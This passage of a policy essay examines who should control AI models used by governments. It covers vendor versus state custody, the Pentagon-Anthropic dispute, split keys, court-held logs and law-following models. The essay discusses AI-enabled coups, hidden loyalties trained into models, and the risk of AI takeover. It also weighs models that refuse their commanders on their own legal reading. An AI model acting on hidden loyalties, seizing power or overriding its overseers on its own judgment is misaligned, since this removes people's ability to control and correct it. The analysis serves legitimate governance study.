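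The National Law Review's summary of the software licence doesn't mention AI models, so a vendor whose model helped prosecutors search evidence would have to decide whether the model counted as business software or a related cloud service. A cautious vendor might leave, since the penalties for serving the court unlawfully are severe and it may face none for abandoning a customer. But Belgium has called for the EU to block the sanctions. If the EU did so, a vendor that operates on both continents might break European law by leaving and American law by staying.

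Peter Harrell, a Georgetown scholar quoted in Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026), thinks the software licence reflects a worry about driving Europeans away from American technology. If he's right, customers who can leave have some protection even from a hostile executive, because the executive has to consider what its own companies would lose. A court with no alternative to its supplier would have less protection.

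Anderson (2026) interviewed Thorne in *US sanctions* after the court changed its software. The headline suggests that the administration may see the ICC as an "institutional pilot". Such sanctions would be hard to repeat against an American court because they rest on an emergency-powers law aimed at foreign threats, and a federal judge is not one. A president who wanted a judge's account closed would probably have to pressure the vendor through its government contracts. The judge could sue, but the vendor could close the account long before another court ruled. If the court ran an open model on its own machines, the vendor would have no account to close.

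## Choosing an arrangement: vendor control, government control and shared control

Running its own model protects a court from a vendor that gives in to the president, and in the same way protects an agency from a vendor that sides with a judge. Nobody knows how to build a switch that works only for the branch that is in the right, so whoever chooses an arrangement has to decide whose misuse of the switch worries them more.

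### The case for government custody

In a democracy, elected officials are supposed to control the armed forces. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026), Emil Michael said that Congress passes surveillance laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. A company that adds its own rules is making policy without having won an election, which Michael called "not democratic." Voters can't remove Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the way they can remove a president who goes too far.

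The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected to leaving operational control with a "private permission structure". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, added that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This is the institute's best point, because a general has to plan around what a supplier could do, and the supplier may have new owners by the time of the operation.

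Michael also worried about reliability in war. On a podcast quoted by SecurityWeek, he said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" that wouldn't "wig out in the middle". Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran, a week after the president told agencies to stop using it. If Anthropic had been able to turn Claude off that week, it would have had to decide whether to do so with people's lives depending on its decision.

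Michael's more dramatic example, a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, is less convincing, because nobody would sensibly run that interception through a language model in a distant data centre, whoever controlled it. The everyday difficulty of unclear limits is more persuasive. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports a senior official's complaint that it was unclear what Anthropic's two limits covered, and that the department couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

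Wei and Shu describe five ways in which a supplier can shape military decisions: it writes refusals into the model, changes the model's behaviour in an update, threatens to withdraw, keeps evidence that the customer can't see, and gradually gets officials used to its limits. Ordinary software companies do most of these things routinely, so the argument applies even if the vendor isn't hostile. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. If it couldn't, that company can disable part of the state, and so can anyone who hacks, buys or blackmails it.

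Grogan adds that a government with its own weights doesn't depend on a vendor's finances or on whether the vendor's staff can get clearances.

### The case for keeping someone outside the building

Whoever controls the building where a delivered model runs can use the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this might matter. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse, stall or leak. If AI systems do those people's work, a leader needs far fewer people to agree. The paper's main concerns are AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that someone builds in during training, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Davidson also discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

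A refusal can matter even if someone else carries out the order. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor that evening. But the resignations showed the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. A vendor that suspends an arrest programme's API key may have a similar effect, even if a rival company takes over the work. The vendor doesn't have this option when the government runs its own copy of the weights.

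The coup argument applies more to future systems than to current ones. In the hypothetical detention case, officers still had to knock on doors, and any of them could have refused. But the model had already replaced the staff who would have read the files and chosen 300 people a day, so fewer people were in a position to object.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also give the Pentagon's position some support, because the people best placed to hide a loyalty in a model work for the company that trains it. A chief executive who could switch off every military model would also be dangerous. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to seize power. The same reasoning applies to concentrated control anywhere, including at Anthropic.

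### How each side answers the other

Michael's democratic argument works while the executive obeys the law. He told DefenseScoop that the department had "always complied", and that no company should set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". But an agency that continues a programme after Congress has defunded it is itself setting policy beyond what Congress has passed. Thayer defends only "lawful operations", and he agrees with Judge Lin that national security mustn't become "a phrase that ends judicial review". Neither man has argued that an agency may ignore an injunction, so their best arguments don't cover the conflicts at issue here.

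They reply, with good reason, that a vendor that can stop an unlawful arrest programme can usually also stop a lawful air-defence system, and that the vendor's own lawyers would decide which was lawful. The law doesn't settle this in advance. The vendor might misread a ruling, or read it correctly and then lose on appeal.

Anthropic doesn't claim a veto over operations. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it accepted that the department "makes military decisions" and said it had never objected to a particular operation. The department can read a fixed ban before it signs and plan around it, which it couldn't do if a company changed its mind during a war. A buyer that dislikes the ban can choose another vendor. Judge Lin called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.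 Thayer would answer that the department is less free to switch once a company's product is embedded in military systems. That is true, and it is a good reason to settle the limits before anyone installs the model.

Michael told CBS News, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." Anthropic complained at the time that wording in the department's latest offer would let officials ignore the safeguards "at will". People usually write limits into a contract because they don't want to rely on trust, so Michael's answer was unlikely to satisfy a company that suspected the limits wouldn't bind officials.

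Custody also has drawbacks for the government. According to MeriTalk, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit on 20 October that companies can't commit to safe development if the department can exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes. They warned that the government might lose access to strong models such as Mythos. Most of the best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, but the incentive they describe would exist under any president. Grogan, who favours government-held weights, predicts a separate classified line of AI whose abilities the public can't "see, measure, or govern". A court would find it very hard to enforce an order against a programme built on such a system, because the judge might not know what the system can do.

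Both sides want Congress to write the rules. Michael says that this is Congress's job, and The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* argues that Anthropic is filling a gap that legislation should fill. A clear statute would be better than a company's policy or a department's memo, but it wouldn't stop an agency that had decided to ignore it.

The strength of each case depends on what the model is used for. The emergency argument is strong for weapons but weak for arrest lists, because a few days' delay in sorting immigration files does little harm. A sensible government might therefore hold the weights for combat systems and leave an outsider some control over programmes aimed at the country's own residents. The obvious way to evade this split is to run the arrest files on the combat system, so the budget and the contract would both have to forbid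 that.

### Ways to divide control

An agency could be required to copy every request to a log that only a court or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) can open. Each entry would include a short code computed from the previous entry, so deletions would be detectable. The log couldn't be used to block a request, but a judge could use it to find out quickly whether the agency had obeyed an order. In an emergency the model would keep running, and the main danger is that officials would use the emergency as an excuse to disconnect the log.

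A court would be a safer holder than an inspector general. By statute, the defence secretary can halt an investigation by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, but must then explain why to Congress. President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance has used a similar arrangement, though not for AI. From 2006 it let the National Security Agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk under strict rules on searching them. In 2009, government lawyers admitted that the agency had been checking new records against a watch list on which only about one in nine numbers met the court's standard. The judge then required court approval for each search, except when there was an imminent threat to life. That exception is a good model for emergencies. But the court learned of the violations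 because the Justice Department reported them, and an agency defying a judge might not do so. If a log went straight to the court, the court could find violations without relying on the government to report them.

Congress could require notice whenever someone removes a filter or trains a model to refuse less. This wouldn't block anybody, and in an emergency the notice could follow the change. Under the defence authorisation act for 2024, the defence department must already tell Congress within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI's contract cites. That rule covers the written policy, not the software. Such rules usually fail because officials keep their actions secret. In January 1986, President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress, which found out ten months later from the press. If the vendor also had to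 give notice, a change to the model would be harder to keep secret.

Splitting a key between institutions gives outsiders more power. In a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key can be the point where a line crosses an axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key.

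The department, the vendor and a court-appointed custodian could each hold one share, with two needed to start the model. The department could then start it with help from either of the others. This deals rather well with the complaint about a private veto, because the vendor could block the department only if the custodian also refused.

Suppose the department could reach the vendor within an hour 95 per cent of the time, and the custodian just as often, with the two chances independent. If it needed only one of them, it would fail about once in 400 attempts (0.05 × 0.05). If it needed both, it would fail about once in ten. An attack on communications would cut off both at once, so the risk of failure would be higher in a war.

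Split keys share the main weakness of hardware locks, since a running machine already has the key. The custodian would have power mostly when the machine restarted or a new version arrived. A committee of Congress probably couldn't hold a share, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber overturn an executive decision. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, splits access to that system's master key among volunteers from several countries. In February 2020 it had to postpone a scheduled key ceremony for a few days because a safe wouldn't open.

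The Pentagon already has agreements with several suppliers. Lee and Ramsden's *One Government, Two Voices* counts seven companies in the contracts the Pentagon announced before the May hearing, while garymarklevin's personal newsletter, *AI AND THE DOD*, lists eight with agreements for classified networks. The Pentagon has fewer models to choose from than either number suggests, because the list of eight includes the chip maker Nvidia as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which are there largely as cloud operators.

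If the department uses several suppliers, no one company can block it, but a court gains nothing from this arrangement unless its order reaches all of them. The arrangement fails in an emergency if nobody has tested the substitute. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output to a common format and deciding beforehand how work will continue at reduced capacity when a model is unavailable.

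Another option is to let an agency run only a fixed version that an independent tester has approved. The tester could block a vendor's doctored update, which the department says it fears, or a version that the department had quietly loosened. The tester couldn't stop officials from misusing an approved version. In an emergency, a repair to a dangerous flaw might have to wait for approval, but if officials may skip the test when they're in a hurry, they will probably skip it often.

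The department tests Claude Gov itself, but it is also the customer, and its policy favours speed. In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) asked for new models to reach users within 30 days of public release and declared that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. A requirement for independent testing would therefore need to be in a statute, or the board could waive it.

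Congress did something similar for weapons in 1983, when it created a testing office inside the department. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until that office has reported. Secretary Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025, so even a testing office created by statute can lose the people who do the tests.

### Models trained to follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose putting the limit in the model itself. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their users, but only within the law. An agent would refuse an order that violated core parts of constitutional or criminal law, as an honest official should. Because current models can read ordinary legal text, O'Keefe and colleagues think a model could follow a broad range of laws as written, not just the few statutes that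 earlier scholars imagined translating into code.

This limit, like any trained-in refusal, works without vendor access. It also fits well with an "any lawful use" clause. In its strategy, the department objects to policies that restrict lawful military uses, and a model that refused only unlawful uses wouldn't restrict lawful ones. But the agency and the judge disagree about what is lawful, so someone has to decide whose interpretation the model should follow.

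A model that follows the agency's lawyers will almost never refuse, and it would have accepted the Justice Department memos that defended torture. A model that predicts how the final appeal will come out may help officials defy an order that still binds them. In March 2025, such a model might have correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would vacate Judge Boasberg's order, and then helped with the deportation flights. Refusing whenever the law is disputed would be even worse, because anyone could stop a programme by filing a lawsuit.

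The best rule for a model is probably the one people already have to follow, which is to obey the latest order from a court with authority over the matter until a court lifts it. Courts could sign their orders digitally so that the model's software could verify them. But an agency running the model on an isolated network could still withhold the order from it, or retrain it to refuse less. A law-following model would therefore restrain careless officials, and junior staff given unlawful instructions, better than a determined agency. It would be more effective combined with a log held by a court, because a judge could then check whether anyone had given the model the order.

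Statutes are harder for a model to apply. In the invented surveillance case, no court had ruled, and a secret memo said that the spending ban didn't cover old records. A model couldn't reliably determine whether that was right from a table of phone locations. It might ask a named official to sign a statement that the work was lawful and funded. The official might hesitate to sign, and a committee or an inspector general could later find a signed statement.

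Critics of the proposals in *AI-Enabled Coups* are more afraid of an AI system seizing power for itself, and they worry that a model that refuses its commanders based on its own reading of the law might be harder to correct. If an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as a takeover by people, a safeguard that cuts the chance of a human coup by 5 percentage points does more harm than good if it raises the chance of an AI takeover by more than half a point. The usual reply is that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with almost everything and get rid of the people who could check it, which would make an AI takeover easier too. Nobody can put reliable numbers on either risk. A narrow rule about obeying court orders seems safer against both risks than asking a model to judge for itself whether a government is legitimate.

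A vendor shouldn't add such a rule on its own initiative because, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports, the D.C. Circuit counts trained-in refusals as manipulating a product and considers such manipulation a "certainty" in Claude's case. Congress or the agency would have to order the rule in writing, and then the vendor could say it was delivering what the customer had asked for.

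### Questions to ask

Before signing, a procurement officer could ask:

- If the vendor and the cloud operator both withdrew tonight, which work would stop tomorrow, and would anyone be in danger?
- Can the vendor suspend one programme without interrupting the others?
- Whose reading of the law does the contract follow while an appeal is pending?
- Who can remove a filter or retrain the model, and who outside the agency would find out?

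A legislator could ask:

- Who can enforce this limit if the attorney general won't?
- Does the ban cover a model the agency already has, or only its next purchase?

A judge could ask:

- Which company or official could actually stop the programme today, and does the order name them?
- Who has the logs, and when does the system delete them?
- How will the vendor learn within hours that a higher court has suspended the order?
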